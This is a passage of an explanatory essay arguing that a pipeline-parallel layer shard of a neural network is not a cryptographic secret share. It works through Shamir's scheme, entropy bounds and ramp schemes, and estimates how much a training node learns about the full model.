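# Why a neural network layer shard is not a cryptographic secret share

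## What do a layer shard and a secret share have in common?

A layer shard is the part of a neural network that one computer holds when many computers train or run the network together. A secret share is one of the pieces that secret sharing, a method from cryptography, makes out of a secret such as a key or a password. Both arrangements spread something valuable over several holders, none of whom has the whole. Some developers of shared training systems infer from this that nobody can take a model whose parts sit on many computers. In secret sharing, an exact definition and a proof support this kind of inference. The inference is less settled for layer shards.

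### How many computers train one network

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of them. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its own tables of weights, applies some simple operations and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. Anyone who has all the weights and knows the architecture (the layout of the layers and the operations inside them) can run the model on their own machines.

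Each layer of a neural network needs only the output of the layer before it, so the network is a chain of functions, which is how Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) write it in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. For a network cut into three blocks of layers, the whole model is F(X₀) = f₃(f₂(f₁(X₀))), where X₀ is the input and each block f has its own weights. A computer that has only the second block's weights can run that block once it receives the first block's activations.

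Training, the process that sets the weights, also follows the chain. A computer runs some text through the network, measures the error of the prediction as a single number, the loss, and then works backwards to find how the loss would change if each number in the calculation were slightly larger. These rates of change are the gradients. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. To work out the gradients for one layer's weights, a computer needs only that layer, the activations that came into it and the gradient that comes back from the layer after it. Alexander Long founded the company Pluralis Research to train models over the internet. In *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (2024), he pointed out that a node (one participating computer) that holds a whole middle layer can do its part of the training without any other layer's weights,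 and he built his proposal on this fact.

Engineers can divide training across machines in several ways. In data parallelism, every machine keeps a complete copy of the network and processes different text, and the machines then reconcile their copies. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a run of consecutive layers, called a stage, and the weights of that stage are the machine's shard. Datacentres combine the two methods for speed and to fit large models into memory. When strangers train a model together over the internet, pure data parallelism gives every participant the whole model from the first day.

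Pluralis Research's system, Agora, uses both. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report a run that produced Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion weights, in 40 days on 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards on internet connections. They cut the network into seven stages and put replicas (copies) of each stage on several nodes, so that the run could continue when a node left. The team counted 669 joins and 607 departures. Because an internet link carries hundreds of megabits a second and a datacentre link carries hundreds of gigabits, they also compressed the traffic between stages roughly a hundredfold.

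Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* describes an example with 13 stages and two nodes on each. A node in the middle of the chain holds four layers. Activations go forward from stage to stage, the last stage computes the loss, and gradients return along the same route. The gradients for the weights themselves never pass between stages. The two nodes on a stage regularly average a small slice of their weights to keep their copies close. According to Pluralis Research, a node that joins late starts empty and downloads a recent snapshot of its assigned stage, which takes between tens of seconds and a few minutes on a steady home connection. The node receives the weights in usable form because it has to multiply with them. Pluralis Research was still running such experiments in September 2026, when it tested a 13-billion-weight model, according to its introduction *What is Agora?*.

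### How secret sharing works

Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented secret sharing in 1979. A dealer who knows the secret mixes it with random numbers to produce one piece for each holder. Shamir's scheme does the mixing with a random polynomial. The dealer also sets a threshold, and any group of holders that reaches it can combine its pieces to recover the secret exactly. A smaller group learns nothing about the secret, however long it studies its pieces.

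Secret sharing helps protect the internet's address system. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* opens with the example of the master key for DNSSEC, the technology that stops forgers from sending people to false websites. ICANN, the non-profit in charge, split the key over seven smart cards and gave each to a person in a different part of the world. Rebuilding the key takes at least five of the cards.

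A secret-sharing scheme must be correct, meaning that enough pieces always give back the secret, and secure, meaning that too few pieces give no information about it. Security depends on the random numbers. They also make every run of the procedure different, so pieces from different runs do not combine, even if the dealer shared the same key each time.

Layer shards resemble this in several ways. A participant with a single node in Agora holds a fraction of the model, just as an ICANN cardholder holds a fraction of what is needed to restore the key. Anyone who wants the whole model or key must persuade other holders to cooperate or steal their parts. Both arrangements survive the loss of a few holders, because five of the seven DNSSEC cards are enough and each stage in Agora has replicas.

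The similarity is weaker when it comes to which groups can reconstruct the whole. In a threshold scheme, any five cards are enough. In the 13-stage example, 13 nodes hold the complete model if each comes from a different stage, but 24 nodes that cover only 12 stages still lack one block of layers. Pipeline training therefore has no threshold in the cryptographic sense, because whether a group can reconstruct the model depends on which stages its nodes hold, not just on how many nodes it has.

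Pipeline training also has no dealer, because the shards are trained in place rather than cut from a finished model. This looks like an advantage in one respect, since a thief could take everything from a dealer. But new nodes need snapshots, and in the Pluralis-8B run these came from storage that Pluralis managed. Since a new node may be assigned to any stage, that storage must cover all of them. The statement by Avraham and colleagues that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" therefore seems to fit the contributors better than the operator.

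### The claim that nobody can take the model

In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argued that when several parties train a model in pieces, everyone has only shards, so no one can set the model up elsewhere or keep a private copy. He called such models "unmaterializable". If this property can be enforced, he wrote, the full model never exists at any one point and extraction "is not possible", because nobody has a full checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights, to pass on.

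The people who train such a model want this property because they hope to be paid for its use. If one participant could copy all the weights and sell the same service for less, or use the model privately, the others would have little chance of recovering their training costs.

Long's conditional matters, but the consequence he draws doesn't follow from the split alone. Under the split, no participant has a full checkpoint. Whether a participant could get one depends on what people do with their pieces, whether they collude, and how much time they have. Enforcing the split is also harder than it looks from the layout, because one person can run several nodes and nodes constantly join and leave.

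His 2024 essay was more careful on this point. Its goal was that no participant or group should be able to obtain a usable model without using more computing power than training it would take. It listed as open research problems how to prevent extraction by people who hold some of the shards, and which ways of cutting the model make extraction hardest. The 2026 Agora report also distinguishes between no party having the complete weights and nobody being able to extract them. Avraham and colleagues attribute the first to model-parallel training. For the second, stronger claim, they point to an additional mechanism, random transforms that keep changing the shards so that pieces from different times do not fit together.

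According to the 2025 version, a model is safe because it is in pieces. This version is worth testing first because it is the simplest and most tempting.

### Dividing a secret is not hiding it

Suppose the secret is the word "password", and four people each hold two letters and know where they go in the word. The first has "pa", the second "ss", the third "wo" and the fourth "rd". No one has the whole word. All four together can write it down, so the arrangement meets the requirement of correctness.

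It fails on security. An outsider who knows only that the secret has eight lower-case letters faces 26⁸ possibilities, about 209 billion. The person who holds "pa" faces only 26⁶, about 309 million. Each share cuts the search by a factor of 676, so two people who pool their letters have 456,976 possibilities left and three people have 676. A computer that tries a million guesses a second would need at most about 2.4 days to find the secret without a share, and about five minutes with one. Real passwords are even easier to guess because they are seldom random strings. Most English speakers who saw "pa" and "wo" in their places would guess the rest.

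If a dealer had used a proper four-of-four scheme, three holders who combined their pieces would still face all 208 billion possibilities. The chapter *Secret Sharing* illustrates the same point with a 500-bit secret that a dealer cuts into five 100-bit pieces. The first holder can tell whether the secret could be all zeros or all ones. That alone disqualifies the scheme, because the definition requires that a group too small to recover the secret learn nothing about it.

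In plain pipeline training, a node's layer shard contains the model's actual weights for those layers, just as the first person's piece contains the actual letters "pa". No random numbers mask the weights, so a shard is not a secret share, and theorems about secret shares don't apply to it.

This does not yet refute Long, because a scheme can leak information and still be hard to exploit. The last two letters of a password are quick to guess, but the missing seventh of an 8.6-billion-weight model is more than a billion numbers on average, and nobody will find them by trying combinations. How hard the leak is to exploit depends on how much the known layers help someone rebuild the others, and the password example is a poor guide to that.

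### Three ways for something to be secure

"Not possible" can mean several things in security work, and the differences decide what sort of evidence a claim needs.

Information-theoretic security holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power because the data the attacker has doesn't contain enough information to recover the secret. For example, a person who wants to carry a four-digit PIN on a card can add a random digit to each digit of the PIN, write only the last digit of each sum on the card, and leave the list of random digits at home. A thief who steals the card learns nothing about the PIN. Each of the 10,000 possible PINs would produce the same card with some choice of random digits, and no computer can tell which choice the person made. The card and the list are in effect two secret shares with a threshold of two. The protection fails if the thief gets both, or if the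 person reuses the random digits for another PIN.

With computational security, an attacker has enough information to recover the secret, but every known method needs an infeasible amount of computation. The padlock in a web browser indicates this kind of protection. RSA, a cryptographic system that many websites use to prove their identity, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. An attacker with unlimited time could find them, and nobody has proved that factoring must be slow on ordinary computers. People trust RSA because mathematicians have searched publicly for a fast method for decades without finding one, and because so many systems depend on the same problem that a breakthrough would be hard to miss.

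An empirical security claim rests on measurements of how much work it took to carry out the attacks people have tried. For example, testers attack a safe with drills and grinders and rate it by how many minutes it holds out. The rating is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't cover tools the testers didn't use. Computational security also ultimately depends on failed attempts to break something, but thousands of people have studied the precisely stated problem of factoring, while a safe's rating comes from one crew testing one product.

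Long and colleagues make an empirical claim about shards that they disguised with changing transforms. They took layers of a language model with about a billion weights, stitched together mismatched pieces from different times, and retrained the result until it worked again. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch to the same standard. That figure is for the retraining attack and model they tested, and a better attack would lower it.

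## Why do too few secret shares reveal nothing at all?

Secret sharing offers information-theoretic security, and the proof needs little more than school algebra. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the scheme and its proof in two pages. It opens with eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but everyone else can. Eleven people can form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's (k, n) threshold scheme, with n pieces and a threshold of k, gives each person a single number instead of keys.

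### Arithmetic that wraps around

The scheme uses whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96. After each calculation, we divide the result by 97 and keep the remainder, so 60 + 50 = 110 becomes 13 and 20 × 17 = 340 becomes 49. If the result is negative, we add 97 until it is in range, so 5 − 8 = −3 becomes 94.

Division works too, because 97 is a prime number. Every number except 0 has a partner that multiplies with it to give 1. For example, 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps to 1, so multiplying a number by 49 halves it. A finite field is a finite set of numbers with this kind of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The numbers modulo 100 don't form one, because 1 has no half. Twice any number is even, and it stays even after subtracting 100.

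### Sharing the number 42

The dealer picks a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. Here the secret is 42, the prime is 97, and any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret. The dealer draws two random numbers between 0 and 96, say 17 and 58, and writes down a polynomial that starts with the secret:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 58x²

The polynomial equals 42 at x = 0. The dealer gives holder 1 the value at x = 1, holder 2 the value at x = 2, and so on.

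| Holder | Calculation | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 17 + 58 = 117 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 + 34 + 232 = 308 | 17 |
| 3 | 42 + 51 + 522 = 615 | 33 |
| 4 | 42 + 68 + 928 = 1,038 | 68 |
| 5 | 42 + 85 + 1,450 = 1,577 | 25 |

The dealer then destroys the 17 and the 58. Everyone may know the prime, the threshold and which holder has which number.

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a curve of this type. Three holders can therefore reconstruct the curve and read off its value at 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3 there is a shortcut: three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. The shares contain the secret once each, so it survives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 times. They contain the 17 once, twice and three times, which comes to 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, and the 58 once, four times and nine times, which comes to 3 − 12 + 9 = 0. The random numbers cancel and leave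 the secret:

3·20 − 3·17 + 33 = 42

Holders 3, 4 and 5 can do the same with the multipliers 10, −15 and 6. They get 330 − 1,020 + 150 = −540, and adding 97 six times gives 42 again.

### Two shares fit every secret

Suppose holders 1 and 2 pool their shares and try to work out the secret without a third. They know the form of the polynomial, s + ax + bx², but none of its three numbers. Their shares give them two equations:

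s + a + b = 20
s + 2a + 4b = 17

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves 2b = s − 23. Every number modulo 97 has exactly one half, so each guess at the secret s gives exactly one b. The first equation then gives exactly one a, so every guess fits both equations equally well. For example, guessing 0 gives a = 80 and b = 37, and the polynomial 80x + 37x² equals 20 at x = 1 and 17 at x = 2, modulo 97.

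| Guessed secret | a | b | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 37 | 20 | 17 | 88 |
| 1 | 30 | 86 | 20 | 17 | 89 |
| 42 | 17 | 58 | 20 | 17 | 33 |
| 50 | 5 | 62 | 20 | 17 | 41 |
| 96 | 33 | 85 | 20 | 17 | 87 |

Only the third share separates the guesses, and the two holders don't have it.

The two shares leave every secret possible, and because the dealer chose a and b uniformly at random, they also don't change how likely each secret is. There were 97 × 97 = 9,409 equally likely pairs, and for each secret exactly one of them produces the shares 20 and 17. The chance of seeing these shares is therefore 1 in 9,409 whatever the secret is. If the holders thought beforehand that the secret was 42 with 90% probability and 7 with 10%, they should think the same afterwards.

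The argument works for any two holders i and j. The algebra requires dividing by i, j and the difference between them, and none of these is 0 as long as the holders have different numbers from 1 to 96. Nobody can have the number 0, since f(0) is the secret. With the prime 97, the scheme can therefore serve at most 96 holders.

Without the wrap-around, the two holders could narrow the secret from 97 candidates to 27. Their shares would be 117 and 308, and the same algebra in ordinary whole numbers gives s = 2b − 74, so the secret would have to be even. Because neither a nor b can be negative, it would also have to lie between 0 and 52. A modulus of 100 would remove the size limit but still reveal that the secret is even.

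### Zero information, and why a faster computer is no help

Information theory expresses this result using entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a number equally likely to be any of 97 values has about 6.6 bits. H(S | Y) is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Y. The mutual information, I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y), is how much seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about S.

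Two shares leave the probabilities of all secrets unchanged, so the uncertainty stays the same as well:

I(secret; any two shares) = 0

*On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) uses this form for its general definition, which requires a k-out-of-n system to satisfy H(s | any k pieces) = 0 and H(s | any k − 1 pieces) = H(s). Neither equation has a term for time, money or computers.

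Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower". The example shows that Shamir's scheme is secure even against such an enemy. An attacker with two shares and an unlimited computer can list every polynomial that fits them, but the list has 97 entries, one for each possible secret, and the shares give no way to tell which is correct. An attacker trying to break RSA by brute force, by contrast, can check each guess by multiplying the two candidate factors.

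An attacker may be able to check guesses without using the shares. Someone who guesses a password can try it on the website, and someone who guesses a model's weights can run the model and see whether it writes sensible text. Secret sharing doesn't prevent this, but it guarantees that an attacker with k − 1 shares has no advantage over an attacker with none.

Sometimes the holders themselves want a way to check the secret they recover. Karnin and colleagues proved that if k honest shares must always be enough to recover the secret, and no share is longer than the secret, the system cannot detect a holder who submits a false share. They proposed publishing the output of a one-way function (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) applied to the secret, so that the holders can check their result. They noted that the security is then only computational, because an attacker with enough computing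 power can test every candidate against the published value.

### When all the shares are needed

If every holder must take part, a simpler method uses only addition. Suppose three holders are to share a layer's four weights, 12, −5, 30 and 7, using arithmetic modulo 97, so −5 becomes 92. For each weight, the dealer gives holders A and B each a separate random number between 0 and 96, and gives holder C the number that makes all three add up to the weight.

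| Weight | Holder A (random) | Holder B (random) | Holder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58 | 71 | 77 |
| −5 (as 92) | 11 | 64 | 17 |
| 30 | 83 | 29 | 15 |
| 7 | 40 | 5 | 59 |

In the first row, 58 + 71 + 77 = 206, which wraps to 12. If A and C collude, their numbers add to 38, so they know the weight is 38 plus B's number. Each possible weight matches exactly one number B could hold, and all of those numbers are equally likely, so A and C learn nothing about the weight. Karnin and colleagues described a version in which the last holder gets the secret plus all the random numbers, and the other holders subtract their numbers to recover the secret. If any piece is lost, the secret is lost too, which they called the "silverfish threat" after an insect that eats punched cards.

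In the example, A, B and C each hold four numbers, as many as the original table. The shares protect the weights, but together they take up three times the space.

### Why a share cannot be smaller than the secret

The extra space is unavoidable. Karnin and colleagues proved that in any k-out-of-n system, each piece must have at least as much entropy as the secret.

By the security condition, any k − 1 holders know nothing about the secret, so their uncertainty about it is still the full H(s). When one more holder adds his piece, the correctness condition guarantees that the group knows the secret exactly, so its uncertainty falls to 0. His piece has therefore removed H(s) bits of uncertainty. A piece cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so each piece must have entropy of at least H(s).

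For example, suppose the secret can be any of 97 numbers but the last holder's piece can take only ten values. The other holders could try all ten, and each would lead them to one secret. That would leave at most ten candidates, so they could rule out at least 87 numbers without the last holder's piece, although the security condition requires that they rule out none.

In formula form, for holder i and any group of k − 1 others:

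H(vᵢ) ≥ I(s; vᵢ | the others' pieces) = H(s) − 0 = H(s)

Here vᵢ is the holder's piece, and the middle term is the information it adds for people who already have the others' pieces.

The theorem also gives a second reason why a layer shard is not a secret share. Suppose seven nodes each hold a different stage of Pluralis-8B. If the first six shards together revealed nothing about the model, the seventh would have to supply all of it. But the seventh contains only its own layers, so it could do this only if those layers determined all the others, and then that single shard would reveal the whole model.

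The size of real shares follows from the same theorem. At 16 bits per weight, Pluralis-8B takes up about 17 gigabytes, and each node would need a share of that size, compared with about 2.5 gigabytes for an average stage. Because the theorem concerns entropy rather than file size, a dealer could make the shares smaller by compressing the weights before splitting them. The reduction depends on how predictable the weights are.

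Shares can be smaller under a weaker standard of secrecy. Karnin and colleagues described a dealer who splits a 1,000-bit secret into ten 100-bit segments and mixes them together, so that each trustee gets only 100 bits and any ten trustees can recover the secret. Nine trustees still know nothing about any single segment, but they have 900 bits of information about the segments together, so learning one segment would let them work out the other nine. This might be good enough for a random key, but it suits a neural network less well, since an attacker may be able to predict some weights or look them up in an earlier public version.

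### What the guarantee depends on

The dealer must choose the coefficients uniformly at random from all 97 values, including 0. If holders 1 and 2 knew that the dealer had picked b only from 0 to 9, the equation 2b = s − 23 would leave them ten candidates for s instead of 97. If the dealer excluded only b = 0, so that the polynomial always had an x² term, they could still rule out 23 as the secret.

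The random numbers must also be new for every secret. If the dealer shared 50 with the same 17 and 58 used for 42, holder 1 would receive 20 for the first secret and 28 for the second, and could tell without any other shares that the second secret was 8 larger. Each of a network's billions of parameters is a separate secret, so with a threshold of three, each sharing of Pluralis-8B would need about 17 billion new random numbers. Fresh numbers also let the dealer replace the shares without changing the secret, as Shamir suggested. If the dealer instead uses a program to stretch a short random seed into a long list of numbers, the sharing is computationally secure at best, because an attacker with enough time can try every seed.

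Secret sharing uses a finite set of numbers because nobody can choose uniformly from all real numbers. Neural networks calculate with fractions, which computers store as floating-point numbers, rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Sharing these directly would be convenient, but any random choice would have to favour some region, so the share would hint at the secret. If the dealer adds noise that is usually between −10 and 10 to the secret and the share is 35, a secret of 30 is far more likely than one of −30.

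Makkonen and Hollanti (2022), in *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication over Complex Numbers*, calculated how large the hint is. In their example, three holders share a real number a with a threshold of two. Holder i receives a + r·αᵢ, where r is random noise from a bell curve and αᵢ is a fixed number other than 0. One share reveals at most

½ log₂(1 + σₐ² / (αᵢ²σᵣ²)) bits,

where σₐ and σᵣ are the typical spreads of the secret and the noise. With noise ten times as wide as the secret, a holder with α = 1 learns up to 0.0072 bits and a holder with α = 3 up to 0.0008 bits. Wider noise reduces these amounts but never to zero. They also add up: with separate noise for each of 8.6 billion weights, the first holder could learn as much as 62 million bits about the model.

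Wider noise also reduces accuracy. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers around ten million are rounded to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.25 hidden under noise of that size is rounded away, so the holders could not recover it even if they all cooperated.

Perfect secrecy fails over the real numbers because their range is endless, which rules out a uniform random choice among them. Real numbers between 0 and 1 that wrap around at 1 do allow a uniform choice and can hide a secret perfectly, but computers can't store them exactly, so in practice the wrap-around numbers have to be whole. *Analog Secure Distributed Matrix Multiplication* (Makkonen and Hollanti, 2025) describes the usual conversion, which scales the data to integers and works modulo a large prime. Scaled by 10,000, a weight of −0.0523 becomes −523, or 65,014 modulo the prime 65,537, and Shamir's proof then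 applies to it. The digits beyond the fourth decimal place are lost, which is usually tolerable for storing and recovering weights. Calculating with the shares is harder, because products grow quickly and a result that overflows the prime is badly wrong. Hardware also handles floating-point numbers much faster, which is why Makkonen and Hollanti accept a small leak, limited to a chosen amount δ per number, in place of perfect secrecy.

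With a threshold of three, two colluding holders learn nothing about the secret, but three can recover it. The threshold applies to shares rather than people, so a person who joins an open network under three names and receives three shares can recover the secret alone. The protection also ends when honest holders combine their shares. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that reads any three executives' cards, briefly rebuilds the company's signature key and then destroys it. Everyone has to trust that machine. A network running a secret-shared model would need a trusted machine like this for every calculation, unless its nodes could compute on the shares without combining them.

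The threshold guarantee also holds only if each share is either stolen or safe. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns a little about every share, for instance by eavesdropping on all the computers. *Bounds on the Statistical Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (2024) covers the case in which every bit of every share leaks with some errors. For schemes in which each bit of the secret is the sum of the matching bits of all the shares, the leak shrinks exponentially with the number of holders who don't collude. If the attacker reads each bit correctly three times out of four, two shares leak at most a sixteenth of a bit about each bit of the secret, and ten shares leak less than a millionth.

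## What does a single layer shard reveal?

The password example suggested that a layer shard, unlike a secret share, gives its holder part of the secret. We can use entropy to prove this for any network and to measure how much a shard reveals.

### The calculation

Let W be all the weights of a model and Wᵢ the weights of stage i, which one node holds. If the shard were a secret share, the mutual information I(W; Wᵢ) would be 0.

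Mutual information is the same in both directions. Seeing the shard reduces the uncertainty about the model by exactly as many bits as seeing the model would reduce the uncertainty about the shard. It is easier to start from the model:

I(W; Wᵢ) = H(Wᵢ) − H(Wᵢ | W) = H(Wᵢ) − 0 = H(Wᵢ)

Someone who has the whole model can read stage i from it, so H(Wᵢ | W), the uncertainty that remains about the shard, is 0. All the information in a shard is therefore information about the model.

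Suppose each of the four weights from the earlier example, 12, −5, 30 and 7, could have been any of 97 values with equal probability. Together they have 26.4 bits of entropy. A node that holds the first two in plaintext has learned 13.2 bits and lacks the other 13.2. Holder A in the additive scheme had four numbers, 58, 11, 83 and 5, but learned 0 bits about the weights.

The result is 0 for a layer shard only if H(Wᵢ) is 0, which means that everyone could already predict the shard. For example, if developers start from a public model and leave some layers unchanged, a node that receives one of those layers gains no new information. Newly trained layers have entropy above 0, but the exact amount is hard to determine because it depends on what the attacker already knows about the training data, the code and earlier versions.

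Stages that train together also depend on each other, so a shard may contain information about the rest of the model. H(Wᵢ) already includes this information and limits it, because half a gigabyte of weights can't remove more than half a gigabyte of uncertainty. In the extreme case, where every layer uses the same weights, one shard contains the whole model.

### The same result from file sizes

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. If developers cut it into 32 equal shards, each node stores half a gigabyte. In a perfect secret-sharing scheme that needs all 32 shares, each node would store about 16 gigabytes, because a share can't be smaller than the secret, and the nodes would store about 512 gigabytes in total.

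Compression makes both the shards and the shares smaller but doesn't change the ratio between them. If lossless compression reduces the 16 gigabytes to 12, the average shard is 0.375 gigabytes and each share is 12 gigabytes, still 32 times as large.

A pipeline needs one node from every stage, but this rule does not allow smaller shares than a threshold does. *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (Williamson, 2026) gives the size bound in a form that covers any rule about who may recover the secret. If adding one holder turns a group that may not recover the secret into one that may, that holder's share must have at least as much entropy as the secret. Every node in a pipeline can be that holder, since it can join a group with one node from each of the other stages. A dealer can meet the bound by making one additive share per stage and giving replicas of a stage the same share.

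### Cutting uses no random numbers

The extra 496 gigabytes in the perfect scheme are random numbers. Blundo, Giorgio Gaggia and Stinson, in *On the Dealer's Randomness Required in Secret Sharing Schemes*, define the dealer's randomness as the entropy of all the shares together for someone who knows the secret. In the additive scheme with three holders, 97 × 97 combinations of shares are equally likely to someone who knows that the weight is 12, which gives 13.2 bits of randomness for that weight. Layer shards have 0 bits, because anyone who knows the model knows every shard.

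Blundo and Masucci prove in *Randomness in Multi-Secret Sharing Schemes* that the dealer in a perfect scheme with a threshold of k needs randomness of at least k − 1 times the entropy of the secret. For a threshold of 32 and a 16-gigabyte secret that can't be compressed, the dealer needs at least 31 × 16 = 496 gigabytes of random data, or about four trillion coin tosses.

| | 32 layer shards | 32 perfect shares, all needed |
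|---|---|---|
| Size of each piece | 0.5 GB | 16 GB |
| Size of all pieces | 16 GB | 512 GB |
| Random numbers that the dealer adds | 0 GB | 496 GB |
| What one piece reveals | all of its content | nothing |

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the texts in random order, but this randomness helps create the secret and doesn't hide it afterwards. If a bank generates a random eight-digit code and gives one employee the first four digits, the employee knows half of the code, however carefully the bank generated it.

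Cutting the model in a cleverer way wouldn't help either. Developers could give each node every thirty-second weight or only the last few bits of each weight, or they could scramble the weights with a public formula before cutting, but a fixed rule would still determine the node's piece from the model. An attacker with unlimited computing power could apply the rule to every possible model and eliminate those that give a different piece. This would eliminate nothing only if every model gave the same piece, and then the piece would be useless.

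### Schemes that leak on purpose

Cryptographers also study schemes that give up some secrecy to make the shares smaller. Stinson (2017), in *Optimal Ramp Schemes and Related Combinatorial Objects*, describes a ramp scheme as having two thresholds. Groups no larger than the lower threshold learn nothing about the secret, groups that reach the upper threshold recover it, and groups in between may learn part of it.

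The polynomial from the previous section, 42 + 17x + 58x² modulo 97, becomes a ramp scheme if the dealer treats both 42 and 17 as the secret and only 58 as random. The shares stay the same, so holder 1 still has 20 and holder 2 still has 17. Three holders can still reconstruct the polynomial and recover both secret numbers. One holder learns nothing, because for every pair of secret numbers, exactly one random number would have produced that holder's share.

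Two holders who combine their shares learn something about the secret. Only 97 of the 9,409 possible pairs fit both shares, including (0, 80), (1, 30) and the correct pair, (42, 17), so their uncertainty falls from 13.2 bits to 6.6. In exchange for this leak, each holder stores only one number, although the secret consists of two.

*Strongly Secure Ramp Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Iwamoto and Yamamoto, 2018) gives the general pattern. If a secret consists of L equal parts, shares can be as small as 1/L of the secret, and each holder beyond the lower threshold then reveals another 1/L of it. This regular pattern is a design choice. The general definition used in *SEC* (2026) guarantees nothing about groups between the thresholds, and some of them may even recover the whole secret.

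Plain layer shards are at the far end of this scale. If a model is split into 32 equal, independent stages, L is 32 and each shard reveals 1/32 of the secret. The lower threshold is therefore 0, which Stinson's definition excludes because it requires that any single share reveal nothing. Nodes on the same stage hold nearly the same weights, so the leak grows with the number of different stages a group of nodes covers.

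### Which part leaks

Two schemes can leak the same number of bits and differ in what the holders can do with them. In the polynomial example, holders 1 and 2 know how the two secret numbers depend on each other, but each number alone could still be anything from 0 to 96. If the dealer had also given a share to holder 96, its value would be 83, since 96 is the same as −1 modulo 97 and 42 − 17 + 58 = 83. Holders 1 and 96 could subtract their shares:

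20 − 83 = −63, which wraps to 34 = 2 × 17

They now know the 17 but nothing about the 42. This also leaks 6.6 bits. Iwamoto and Yamamoto point out the same weakness in a polynomial scheme modulo 17, where holders 3, 6 and 15 can work out one of two secret numbers.

A ramp scheme is strong if no group below the upper threshold can recover any part of the secret outright. It is partially decryptable if such groups can recover some parts completely and learn nothing about the others. For example, suppose the secret is a personal record with a name, an address, a job, an income and a bank account. If a fifth of the information leaks, it is much worse for the holders to get the bank account than a mixture of all five entries that reveals none of them outright. Partial decryption is harmless only if the secret is meaningless when a part is missing.

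Layer sharding is a partially decryptable scheme. Iwamoto and Yamamoto show that a dealer can always make such a scheme strong, without enlarging the shares, by mixing the parts of the secret with a suitable public matrix. Their proof assumes that the parts are random and independent, and trained weights are neither. Mixing would also prevent 32 nodes holding half a gigabyte each from running the network, because each node has to multiply by the actual weights of its own stage.

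Whether the leak from a layer shard is harmless therefore depends on whether a single stage has a meaning of its own.

### What a working node sees

A node in a training run has its weights and the data that passes through its stage, because it needs both to do its part of the calculation.

| What the node has in the clear | What it is for | Which stages affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of its stage | The calculation itself | All, through training |
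| Activations from the previous stage | Input | All earlier stages |
| Activations for the next stage | Output | Its own and all earlier stages |
| Gradients from the next stage | Working out its own gradients | All stages |
| Gradients for its own weights | The next change to its weights | All stages |
| Optimiser state | Smoothing these changes over time | All stages, over many steps |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Many optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients as their state. A node also knows the width of the network, because its weight tables have to match it. The width is how many numbers each stage passes on for every token (a word or piece of a word). Under Long and colleagues' proposal the architecture can be public, so a node learns nothing secret from the width.

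All of this adds to the calculation at the start of the section. The shard alone reveals H(Wᵢ) bits. If Vᵢ is everything else that the node sees, the total is

I(W; Wᵢ, Vᵢ) = H(Wᵢ) + I(W; Vᵢ | Wᵢ)

The last term is how much the traffic reveals about the model to someone who already has the shard. It can't be negative, so a working node learns at least H(Wᵢ) about the model.

A node receives a large number of activations. Long and colleagues calculated the overhead of their method for a model with about a billion weights and a width of 2,048, which processed four texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. Each batch sends 4 × 1,024 × 2,048 activations, about 8.4 million numbers, across every stage boundary. After 120 batches, a node has received about as many numbers as the model has weights. But many of these numbers will be redundant, and recovering weights from the activations they produced is hard,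 so the node can't necessarily reconstruct the model.

A node that can match the activations to the original text has something more useful, which is a set of input-output examples for all the earlier stages combined. Long and colleagues want their method to work even when the training data is public. Their protocol makes this matching harder by assigning nodes to stages at random and not disclosing which stage a node has. It can't hide the first and last stages, because the first receives the text and the last computes the loss.

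### A layer is a working part

Holder 1 in the polynomial example can do nothing with the number 20 alone, but the weights of a stage define a function. Their holder can feed in activations and see the output, change a weight and measure the effect, train the stage further, or build it into another network.

Developers do reuse parts of networks in this way. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), training of Solar Open 2, a language model with several hundred billion weights, started from pieces of the previous version, even though the architecture had changed. The developers copied the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because both versions use the same 196,608 tokens and the new model could keep what the old one had learned about their meaning. They also copied the weights for attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other, wherever the table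 shapes still matched. In a pipeline, the first stage normally holds the token table.

We can't tell from this case how much a single layer shard is worth, because the developers had the whole old model to reuse and still had to train the new one at large scale. But nobody could reuse a secret share this way.

A shard may also reveal something about the model's training data. *WARP* (2026) presents a method that estimates from a model's weights how much of its training data came from each subject area. In the best results on two small language models, the estimated proportions were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and about 12 for GPT-2-Small. WARP analysed complete models, so a single shard might reveal less.

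### What one shard does not give

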